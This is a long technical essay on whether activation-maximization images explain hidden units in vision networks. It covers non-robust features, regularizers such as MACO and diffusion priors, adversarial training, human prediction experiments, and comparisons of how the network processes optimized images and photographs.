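If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and do badly on the test. The network in the last row did much better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned from the faint changes. The random version is slightly less clear evidence, because the changes can contain traces of visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that attributes a small part of the accuracy to such traces.

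The faint changes therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and predict their labels. Different networks seem to pick up similar patterns. The team trained five architectures on the changed pictures, and those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Regularizers suppress fine patterns of this kind in optimized images. Ilyas and colleagues argue that making explanations look natural hides features that the network uses. If they are right, a clean picture of wings could leave out much of what drives the unit. But they tested whole classifiers and did not measure how much any single unit depends on such patterns.

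A calculation in the style of their theoretical model shows how a faint pattern can dominate an optimized image. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a linear classifier has to separate airliners from airships using two independent features. The amount of wing shape averages 1 for airliners and −1 for airships, with a variance of 1. The amount of some faint texture averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. Each feature is equally reliable, because its average is one standard deviation from zero. The best classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its average divided by its variance:

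$$w_{\text{wing}} = \frac{1}{1} = 1 \qquad w_{\text{texture}} = \frac{0.1}{0.01} = 10$$

The optimized image for a linear unit is a scaled copy of its weights, so this unit's image would contain ten times as much texture as wing. The texture is also non-robust, because a change of only 0.2 turns its typical value for an airliner into the typical value for an airship.

### What the invisible patterns are

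People may be able to read some of these patterns when asked. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images. Choosing from given labels is easier than noticing a pattern unprompted, and the images may have differed from the ones Ilyas and colleagues used. Still, a viewer who doesn't mention the stripes might have recognized something in them.

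The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with visible ones from those that are artifacts of the dataset. An entangled pattern looks meaningless alone but occurs with something people recognize. For example, the speckle in the wing picture could be a trace of how light falls on riveted metal, which is part of how wings look. It could also come from the way one website compresses its airplane photographs, in which case it would predict wings but have nothing to do with them.

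Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the patterns are informative in any deeper sense. They trained networks in several ways on a dataset that contained only a classifier's non-robust features. On small ImageNet pictures, ordinary training with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with the original photographs. A diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy pictures, kept only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

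That is a good reason not to treat every faint texture as an undiscovered concept. But the supposed wing unit belongs to a classifier trained with labels, the setting where the shortcuts work. An explanation of what drives the unit therefore has to include any shortcut it responds to.

Some adversarial changes exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights rather than predictive patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these blind spots bugs. To identify bugs, they trained four more copies of a network, each from different random starting weights. They attributed an adversarial change to patterns in the data if it also substantially altered the copies' outputs, and to a bug if it hardly altered them. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, very small changes often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly used non-robust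 features.

If the stripes in the wing picture also activated corresponding units in such copies, they would be less likely to be a quirk of one network. The researcher would first have to find those units, which is harder than comparing class outputs because the copies may arrange their hidden units differently.

### What regularizers remove

The simplest regularizers penalize differences between neighboring pixels. For a row of four pixels, one can add up the squared differences:

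| Pattern | Pixel values | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Gradual ramp | 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | ⅓ |

The penalty is largest for the stripes, but it also favors soft edges over sharp ones. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. According to *Feature Visualization*, both approaches suppress real edges along with the noise, and a filter designed to preserve edges helps only slightly. The image for a unit that responds to the crisp rear edge of a wing might therefore show blurry wings.

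Moving the image randomly by a pixel or so before each step favors patterns that still activate the unit after the shift. Stripes that alternate at every pixel might give an activation of 5 in one position and −5 after a shift of one pixel, which averages to zero, while a wing 60 pixels long gives nearly the same activation in both positions. Small random rotations also favor patterns that still activate the unit after the change, but they can affect the shapes that remain. If a unit responds only to horizontal bars, the optimization may fan the bars out over a few angles so that one is horizontal after each rotation, and a viewer could mistake the fan for swept wings.

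Crawford and colleagues applied such transformations, including random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time. Images designed not to fool other copies of the network kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% of them returned to the correct label. Random transformations may therefore remove many quirks of a single network but leave predictive patterns that people can't see. If stripes remain in the wing picture despite random shifts and crops, that is some reason to take them seriously. However, the network had trained with the same transformations Crawford and colleagues applied, so other transformations might remove fewer quirks.

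Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. Olah's group had the optimization adjust these waves instead of the pixels, and scaled them so that broad waves changed faster. This Fourier parametrization slows the growth of fine patterns but still allows them if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. It also spreads each change over neighboring areas, so some of the shading around a wing may be a side effect of drawing the wing.

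Fine patterns still appear in images optimized for large recent networks. Fel and colleagues averaged ten optimized images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a vision transformer and found far more fine detail than in photographs.

Their alternative is called MACO, for magnitude-constrained optimization. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

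$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big]$$

$r$ stands for the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ for the phases. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ sums the waves into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The idea comes from experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. An edge, for example, appears where many waves line up.

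Because the magnitudes are fixed, every MACO image must contain as much of each wave as an average photograph, whether or not this raises the activation. If the wings use only part of this amount, the rest has to appear elsewhere in the image, probably as texture. To help viewers ignore such texture, Fel and colleagues fade out the areas where the gradients were weakest during the optimization. In one transformer, this changed the average class score only from 5.05 to 5.12, which suggests that the faded areas contributed little. This supports ignoring such areas, but only for class outputs.

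Other results from the same test are less reassuring. When Fel and colleagues also left out the random crops and noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images looked much less like photographs. With the older Fourier method, leaving out the random transformations raised the score from 3.2 to 12.4. So the steps that made the images more natural also prevented most of the activation the optimization could otherwise have reached. The lost activation came from patterns that the transformations suppress, which may be bugs or features that the network uses on photographs.

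MACO's images are at least less specific to one network. Fel and colleagues made images for the classes of a convolutional network and showed them to six other classifiers. These recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% of those from the Fourier method. MACO may remove more quirks of the original network, or other classifiers may just be better at recognizing images that resemble photographs. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. An image may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue that a network has learned.

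### What regularizers draw

A stronger regularizer can contribute shapes of its own. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a second network called a generator learns to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture that looks like an ImageNet photograph. The researcher then adjusts the list instead of the pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \big[\, a(G(h)) - R(h) \,\big]$$

where $h$ is the list, $G(h)$ is the picture that the generator makes from it and $R$ is a penalty on the list. Nguyen and colleagues compare the generator to a painter who can paint many kinds of images from a description. The results have natural colors and coherent objects.

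However, a generator trained on photographs can add wings that it learned from them. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the classifier whose images showed scattered pieces of bell pepper had learned the whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. A generator can't settle this by producing a whole pepper, because it may be unable to produce the skin alone. Similarly, if the supposed wing unit responds to long pale bars, a generator whose training photographs show such bars mainly on airplanes will produce airplanes.

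*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that simpler regularizers have a milder version of this problem. Maximizing $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor acts as a prior, a set of assumptions about which images are likely, independent of the unit. A smoothness penalty amounts to assuming that smooth images are more likely, so the resulting picture reflects both that assumption and what the unit responds to.

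The paper replaces this makeshift prior with one learned from photographs. Out of all distributions of images that reach a chosen average activation, it looks for the one closest to natural images. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL-minimal. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under the natural prior and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. To draw pictures from this distribution, the researchers steer a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

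They tested the method on features from DINOv3, including feature 9863, which seemed to respond to wing-like patterns. They describe this label as a summary for readers, not an established fact about the feature. For 100 random features, four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

Clearer pictures are useful, but the prior can also make them misleading. Suppose that a unit detects bars, and that a loose bar gives an activation of 6 while an airplane wing gives 5. Suppose also that the prior contains ten times as many wings as loose bars. With these invented numbers, the ratio of wings to bars among the pictures is

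$$\frac{q(\text{wing})}{q(\text{bar})} = 10 \times e^{\beta(5-6)} = 10\,e^{-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, wings appear 3.7 times as often as bars, although the unit responds more strongly to bars. With $\beta = 3$, bars appear twice as often as wings, but the pictures are further from natural images.

A researcher could partly correct for this by generating pictures from the same prior without the unit. These would show ten wings for every bar, so if the pictures made with the unit showed only 3.7, the unit must have shifted them towards bars. The correction fails if the prior never produces loose bars. When the paper tested a very narrow prior, a diffusion model trained only on faces, an automatic measure of picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The paper also acknowledges that a natural prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

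A strong regularizer can produce a plausible picture that barely activates the feature. When the same researchers tried a method that steers an image generator with ordinary words, its best picture for the wing-like feature reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. Anyone who publishes an optimized image should therefore report its activation too.

With a weak regularizer, most of the picture may be unreadable patterns, and people will pick out the few shapes they recognize, while a strong regularizer may have produced the wings itself. Making pictures at several strengths can help. If wings appear when random shifts are the only regularizer, they can't have come from an image model. Wings that appear only with a generator trained on photographs are much weaker evidence about the unit.

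### Networks trained to resist small changes

Another way to get readable pictures is to change the network. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each training photograph that increases the network's error most, and the network then learns from the changed version. With $L$ as the error and $\theta$ as the weights, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

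where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Non-robust features become unreliable during this training, so the network learns to depend on them less. Fel and colleagues note that unregularized images from such networks show fewer fine patterns.

The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes two examples. Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier of handwritten digits and then searched for changes that would fool it. To turn a 9 into a 7 or a 4, the search removed part of the loop, as a person might. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did something similar with photographs, allowing changes of up to 30 on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. These changes altered the judgments of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

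The airliner example shows why this happens. For a classifier of that kind, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training acts as if each feature had a larger variance,

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the opponent gets stronger. The added variance hardly matters for the wing shape, which varies a lot anyway, but it greatly reduces the weight of the texture.

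| Training | Weight of wing shape | Weight of texture | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 | 92% |
| Adversarial, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.84 | 0.73 | 86% |
| Adversarial, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.38 | 0.09 | 85% |

Even without a regularizer, the optimized image in the last row contains about four times as much wing as texture. The classifier is also less accurate, because it now makes little use of a reliable feature.

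Clear pictures from adversarially trained networks support the method because they show that optimizing an image can produce recognizable objects with little regularization. The noise in other pictures therefore isn't simply a failure of the optimization. But adversarial training changes which features a network uses, so a picture of wings from such a network is evidence about that network and doesn't show that an ordinary network has the same features.

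Ordinary networks probably do learn some of the same visible features. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a dataset that contained mostly robust features, and ordinary training on it gave good accuracy on unaltered photographs. Ordinary training can therefore find such features when they are available. However, Crawford and colleagues found that the dataset still contained non-robust features. In their version of the experiment, a network trained on it in the ordinary way classified only 2.0% of pictures correctly under a standard attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

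Networks may also come to rely more on shape for other reasons. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites a very large vision transformer that relied on shape 87% of the time when shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people. Another commenter doubts that size alone explains this. Understanding a unit in an ordinary network still requires studying that network, including the patterns that make its pictures hard to read.

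### Deleting the wings

A researcher can measure how much the wings contribute to the activation by erasing parts of the optimized image. In an invented example, the unit's activation is 10 for the full image, 0 for a blank image, 4 for the wings alone, and 7 for the image with only the wings erased.

Adding the wings to a blank image raises the activation by 4, and adding them to the rest of the picture raises it by 3, for an average of 3.5. The same calculation for everything else gives 7 and 6, for an average of 6.5. The wings therefore contribute less to the unit's activation than the rest of the picture does, even if viewers mention only the wings.

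Both deletions are necessary, as some other possible results show.

| Full image | Wings alone | Without wings | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | The wings contribute, but the rest contributes more |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | The wings do most of the work |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | The unit needs the wings and the rest together |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | Either is nearly enough without the other |

In the last case, the wings would appear to hardly matter if someone only erased them, and to explain almost everything if someone only isolated them.

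The way the researcher erases the wings can affect the result. Painting them gray leaves a wing-shaped outline, which might activate a wing detector almost as well as the original. Trying several fillings, such as noise, a blurred background or texture from elsewhere in the picture, is safer. If the unit is a channel and its activation is an average over all positions, erasing any large area will probably lower the activation, so the researcher should also erase areas of the same size that contain no wings. If the wings cover a tenth of the picture and account for a third of the activation, they contribute more per unit of area than their surroundings.

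The wings in an optimized image have speckle on their surface as well as the shape that people see, and this speckle may be one of the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. To check, the researcher can smooth the isolated wings to remove the speckle while keeping the outline sharp. If the activation then drops from 4 to 1, most of the wings' contribution came from the speckle.

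## Whether the images help people predict a unit's response

Erasing parts of an optimized image shows what drives the unit, but not what people learn from the image. If a picture of wings conveys what a unit detects, seeing it should help people predict the unit's responses to new photographs. Researchers have tested this in several experiments since 2020.

People can often guess well without any help, so the useful measure is how much the images add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this explanation utility:

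$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people are right 67% of the time with the images and 60% without them, the images are worth 7 percentage points.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such test on hidden units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They studied channels of InceptionV1 and made optimized images with the 2017 method from Olah's group. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range on ImageNet and the other from the bottom, which made the choice as easy as possible.

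In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized reference images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with optimized images and 91% with photographs.

So optimized images do help people predict how hidden units respond, which counts against the view that viewers only feel they understand. But participants did better with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. Experts did no better than lay participants, and scores were only slightly higher for channels the researchers had picked for their clear images than for random ones.

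Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction. But people can match one airliner to another without knowing which part the unit responds to, so an optimized image could be a better guide to what causes the response and still help people less on this test.

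### Covering part of a photograph

The next experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's response. The researchers reasoned that people who know what causes the response should be able to do this. If a unit responds to wings, for example, covering a wing should reduce its activation more than covering the tail. Participants saw a photograph that activated a unit strongly, along with two copies, each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, over a different place. The researchers placed one square to preserve as much of the activation as possible and the other to remove as much as possible. Participants then chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

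The units came from nine layers of InceptionV1. In all, 323 crowd workers took part, and the main comparison uses 50 people in each of five groups. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts in every condition. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much people in the same group agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

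| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Experts correct | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% | 69% | 0.14 |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% | 0.33 |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% | 0.29 |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% | 0.24 |
| None | 60% | 62% | 0.28 |

Optimized images raised accuracy by 7 points, the same as photographs. Showing both together, as Olah and colleagues recommend, didn't raise it further. Simple rules that use no reference images were almost as accurate. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object is correct 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast. The experts did only slightly better than the other participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

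People who saw optimized reference images agreed with one another less than people who saw no reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use natural images more consistently because they are more familiar. People without reference images may also have shared a habit, such as trying to keep the main object visible. Either way, the low agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that an optimized image gives everyone the same concept.

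Scores varied widely between units. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored clearly below chance on another. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The use of squares is a limitation, since a square that covers a long, narrow wing also covers a lot of sky.

### More networks and harder choices

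Results from InceptionV1 might not apply to other networks, and newer networks might be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as the example images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. Photographs helped more than optimized images in every network tested with both. The researchers didn't test optimized images for vision transformers because they found no method they trusted for making them.

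One of the networks was adversarially trained, and its optimized images helped people substantially more than those of the ordinary version. But photographs helped far more than the optimized images even for this network.

The researchers then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme ImageNet photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell close to chance when the references were optimized images, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs. The 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured is therefore a best case, as they had warned.

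Testing people is expensive, so researchers have also tried simulated viewers, an approach that *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes as a move from human to "in-silico" psychophysics. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that measures how alike two images look. For a new photograph $q$, the program computes

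$$\Delta(q) = \text{average similarity to } E^+ \; - \; \text{average similarity to } E^-$$

where $E^+$ contains the strongly activating reference images and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. If $q^+$ is the correct choice and $q^-$ the wrong one, the program gives the correct choice a probability of

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

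With photographs as references, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human scores allowed. The program also identified untested units as especially easy or hard, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed its predictions. For optimized images, the researchers compared only the averages for whole networks, which also matched well. They then used photographs to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored as the easiest network to interpret, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

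The program compares appearances, with no label for a unit and no information about what a wing is for. If that is enough to predict how people score, people may be passing the test the same way. The program also scored above chance on an untrained network with random weights, apparently because many of the network's units responded to color. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything, let alone a concept.

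### Newer pictures and a flaw in the older test

People predicted units' responses better with images from MACO, the method that keeps the strength of each wave in an image fixed, than with images from the older method. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a version of the covered-patch task, with units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. One group saw images made with the older method, two saw MACO images, one with faded areas and one without, and a fourth saw no images.

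MACO images without fading multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, and MACO images with fading multiplied them by about 2. Someone who would be right 60% of the time unaided would be right about 79% of the time with the first kind and 75% with the second. The older images multiplied the odds by about 1.3, too little to distinguish from no effect. That is consistent with the 2021 experiment, where accuracy rose from 60% to 67%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.35.

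This is the best evidence so far that a better regularizer makes optimized images more informative, but the experiment tested only class outputs, such as "peacock" and "hot dog". These are easier to predict than hidden units, because a viewer who recognizes a peacock in the optimized image only has to keep the peacock visible, while a hidden unit may respond to something with no familiar name. No group saw photographs, so the experiment can't show whether MACO images would help more than photographs.

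Two details of the procedure affect what it can show. In a pilot with 42 people, one of the squares often landed on the background, and even people who saw no images were right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. They also excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance. People can score that low because an image misled them, so excluding them could hide evidence that some images are misleading.

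*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for real photographs, such as those that activate the unit most. This replaces the goal of maximizing the unit's activation. For hidden units, the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, so that grass behind a bird shouldn't appear in the image for a unit that responds to beaks.

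A study with 58 people tested how well viewers could describe and label the pictures. This measures whether a picture is readable, but not whether the description predicts what the unit does. The clarity ratings in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* have the same limitation. A prediction test would be especially useful for VITAL, because its pictures already draw on photographs and the test could check whether people learn more from the pictures than from the photographs themselves.

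Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 people). They could reject the new photograph that resembled the weakly activating references and choose the other.

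Colin and colleagues avoided this shortcut by giving participants no answer options to eliminate. One group clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought a feature was active, and another described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis included 377 people. The median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. But participants saw an optimized image, made with MACO, together with nine photographs and heat maps, so we can't tell how much the optimized image contributed.

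In the experiment, people's confidence was also a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about features from the network DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicking and the lowest agreement between descriptions.

### Which of the older results still stand

The finding that photographs help more than the older optimized images in the two-photograph task still holds, and researchers have repeated it with crowd workers and in several other networks. Elimination might explain part of the gap, because weakly activating photographs may be easier to use for this than weakly activating optimized images. It can't explain all of it, because a gap remained when Borowski and colleagues showed only a single strongly activating image, with no weakly activating ones to eliminate by. In that condition, participants were correct 73% of the time with photographs and 64% of the time with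 optimized images.

The 64% in the same condition is better than guessing, so the older optimized images carry some information of their own, but how much is less certain than the original 82% suggests.

The finding that activation maximization images give people no special insight into the causes of a unit's response also stands for the 2017 method. The question is open for newer methods, because MACO's images did better than the older ones but have not been compared with photographs in this task.

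Comparisons between networks have been less reliable. ResNet-50 originally looked easier to interpret than the vision transformer, because people scored 83% on it and 80% on the transformer. The order reversed when Colin and colleagues subtracted people's scores with uninformative references, which left 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer.

### What success and failure can mean

People who have seen the picture of wings might predict the unit's responses almost perfectly and still have the wrong label. In an invented test of 100 pairs of photographs, the strongly activating photograph shows a whole airliner in 96 pairs and a bird in the other four. Someone who thinks the unit detects wings gets all 100 right. Someone who thinks it detects airplanes gets 96 right and guesses on the birds, for an expected score of 98. Scores on such a test would hardly distinguish the two labels,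 however many people took it.

Predicting some units' responses correctly also doesn't guarantee success with others. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that for every unit a viewer predicts correctly, there is another possible unit that the same viewer would get wrong. It describes this as compatible with the above-chance scores, which came from photographs chosen for their extreme activations.

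Failure is just as ambiguous, because the problem may be the image, the viewer or the unit. Comparing results across image types and groups of viewers can help identify the cause. If people fail with the optimized image but succeed with photographs, the problem is probably the optimized image. If experts do much better than everyone else, the image contains information that most viewers miss. If everyone fails with every kind of image, researchers can try to describe the unit from its measured responses. A short description that lets people predict well would show that the unit is simple and the images were poor. If nobody can find one, the unit may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something that people have no words for.

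### A prediction test for the wing unit

A useful test for the supposed wing unit needs photographs on which the rival accounts disagree. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Photograph | Wings | Long thin bars | Whole airplanes | Objects against blue sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl with spread wings in front of trees | strong | weak | weak | weak |
| Airliner fuselage without wings, in a factory | weak | weak | partial | weak |
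| Wind turbine blades against gray cloud | weak | strong | weak | weak |
| Wind turbine blades against blue sky | weak | strong | weak | strong |
| Airplane wing on a hangar floor | strong | strong | weak | weak |

Turbine blades are shaped much like wings and produce lift in the same way, so the researcher should decide before the test whether they count as wings. Because the fifth account, that the unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things, makes no fixed prediction, the test set should also include whatever else has appeared in the unit's pictures, such as ceiling fans.

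The test could then run as follows.

1. Measure the unit's activation on a few dozen photographs of each kind. This already helps to decide between the accounts, without any viewers.
2. Pair photographs of different kinds, such as an owl and a set of turbine blades, and keep the pairs in which one activates the unit much more than the other.
3. Divide participants at random into five groups. One sees the unit's optimized images, one sees its dataset examples, one sees optimized images for a different unit, one reads only the word "wing", and one gets no help.
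4. Ask everyone to choose the more strongly activating photograph in each pair, and afterwards to write down what they think the unit responds to.

One group sees another unit's images, so its results show how much people gain just from having something to look at. The group given the word "wing" shows how well people would do if they saw only wings in the picture.

Suppose that 60% of people choose the owl over the turbine blades without help, 85% do so after seeing the optimized images, and 95% do so after reading "wing". The images have then conveyed most of what the word conveys. They have helped people predict correctly if the unit responds more to the owl, but if it responds more to the blades, they have misled people and 85% are wrong. Because misleading images can cause below-chance scores, the researcher should keep participants who score below chance, as long as they pass separate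 attention checks.

Detecting a small gain requires many answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 67% at the usual significance level, each group needs about 740 independent answers, and more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A result for one unit also wouldn't show how reliable the method is in general. That would require repeating the test with randomly chosen units, including those whose images nobody can name.

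## Whether an extreme image explains responses to ordinary photographs

An optimized image usually activates a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. It could therefore show what activates the unit most without explaining why the unit responds to the kind of photograph a classifier has to handle, such as one of an airliner parked on a runway.

Optimized images are also easy to tell from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish the two, including optimized images saved partway through the process. It classified 99.5% of new images correctly. It did nearly as well (99.2%) on images made for an adversarially trained network, although optimized images and photographs produce more similar activations in that network. For some of its units, a photograph produces a slightly higher activation than the optimized image.

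An optimized image that looks unlike a photograph can still be informative, just as a pencil sketch can show what a wing is. The difference in appearance becomes a problem if the network also processes the optimized image differently from photographs.

### Comparing paths through the network

All airplanes have wings, so if a network has units that respond to wings, photographs of two different airplanes should activate some of the same units in the layers before the "airliner" output. A good visualization of that output should activate those units too. Photographs of cats should mostly activate other units, such as those for paws, although cats and airplanes photographed against blue sky may activate some of the same ones.

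Geirhos and his co-authors turned this into a test of Inception-V1, using the 2017 visualization method from Olah's group. They visualized class outputs because, unlike a hidden unit, a class output has a known target. In each layer, they measured three similarities:

- between photographs of the same class, which is the most they could expect a good visualization to reach;
- between photographs of different classes, which is what unrelated images have in common anyway;
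- between photographs of a class and optimized images for that class.

The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each image and compares the two rankings. If a layer has $n$ activations and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of activation $i$, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The researchers then rescaled the results:

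$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualization}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

A score of 1 means the optimized images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, while 0 means the images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of another class do.

An invented layer with five units shows how this works.

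| Image | Wing | Engine | Sky | Fur | Paw | Correlation with first airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First airliner | 9 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second airliner | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | −0.6 |
| Optimized "airliner" image | 90 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

The optimized image's score is $(0 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.5$. The score depends only on the order of its activations, so dividing them all by ten would not change it. The test therefore doesn't penalize an image just for being extreme.

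Comparing every pair of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each, and calculated only a sample of the comparisons. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processed optimized images very differently from photographs in the first two thirds of its layers. In those layers, its responses to photographs of a class were about as different from its response to an optimized image for that class as from its responses to photographs of unrelated things. The similarity between optimized images and photographs of the same class rose in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same result. They conclude that these visualizations do not explain how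 the network processes natural images.

A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar image would fail in the same way, so the team repeated the photograph comparisons with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but classifiers usually do 10 to 15% worse on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same class resembled one another more than the optimized images resembled photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliarity of that degree can't explain the result, but the optimized images might be far more unfamiliar to the network than anything in NINCO.

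### How much the different paths matter

The images and ordinary photographs produce similar activations in the late layers, where a wing unit would probably be, but this is partly because of how the images were made. The researchers optimized them to raise a class output, which the network calculates from its last layers, so any image that succeeds must produce some of the right activations there. Similar activations in a late layer can also result from different activations in earlier layers. *Don't trust your eyes* accepts that a visualization might differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the mismatch extended into the middle layers, which respond to more complicated patterns.

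Other reasons to doubt the low scores are stronger. In the invented layer, the optimized image activates the wing unit more than any other unit, yet its correlation with the airliner is 0 because all five units count equally. A real layer has thousands of activations, so a single wing unit would hardly affect the score. Defenders also want an optimized image to show the cause of a response without the sky and runway that usually accompany it, and leaving those out makes the image somewhat less similar to photographs that include them. Photographs of detached wings on a plain background would make a fairer comparison.

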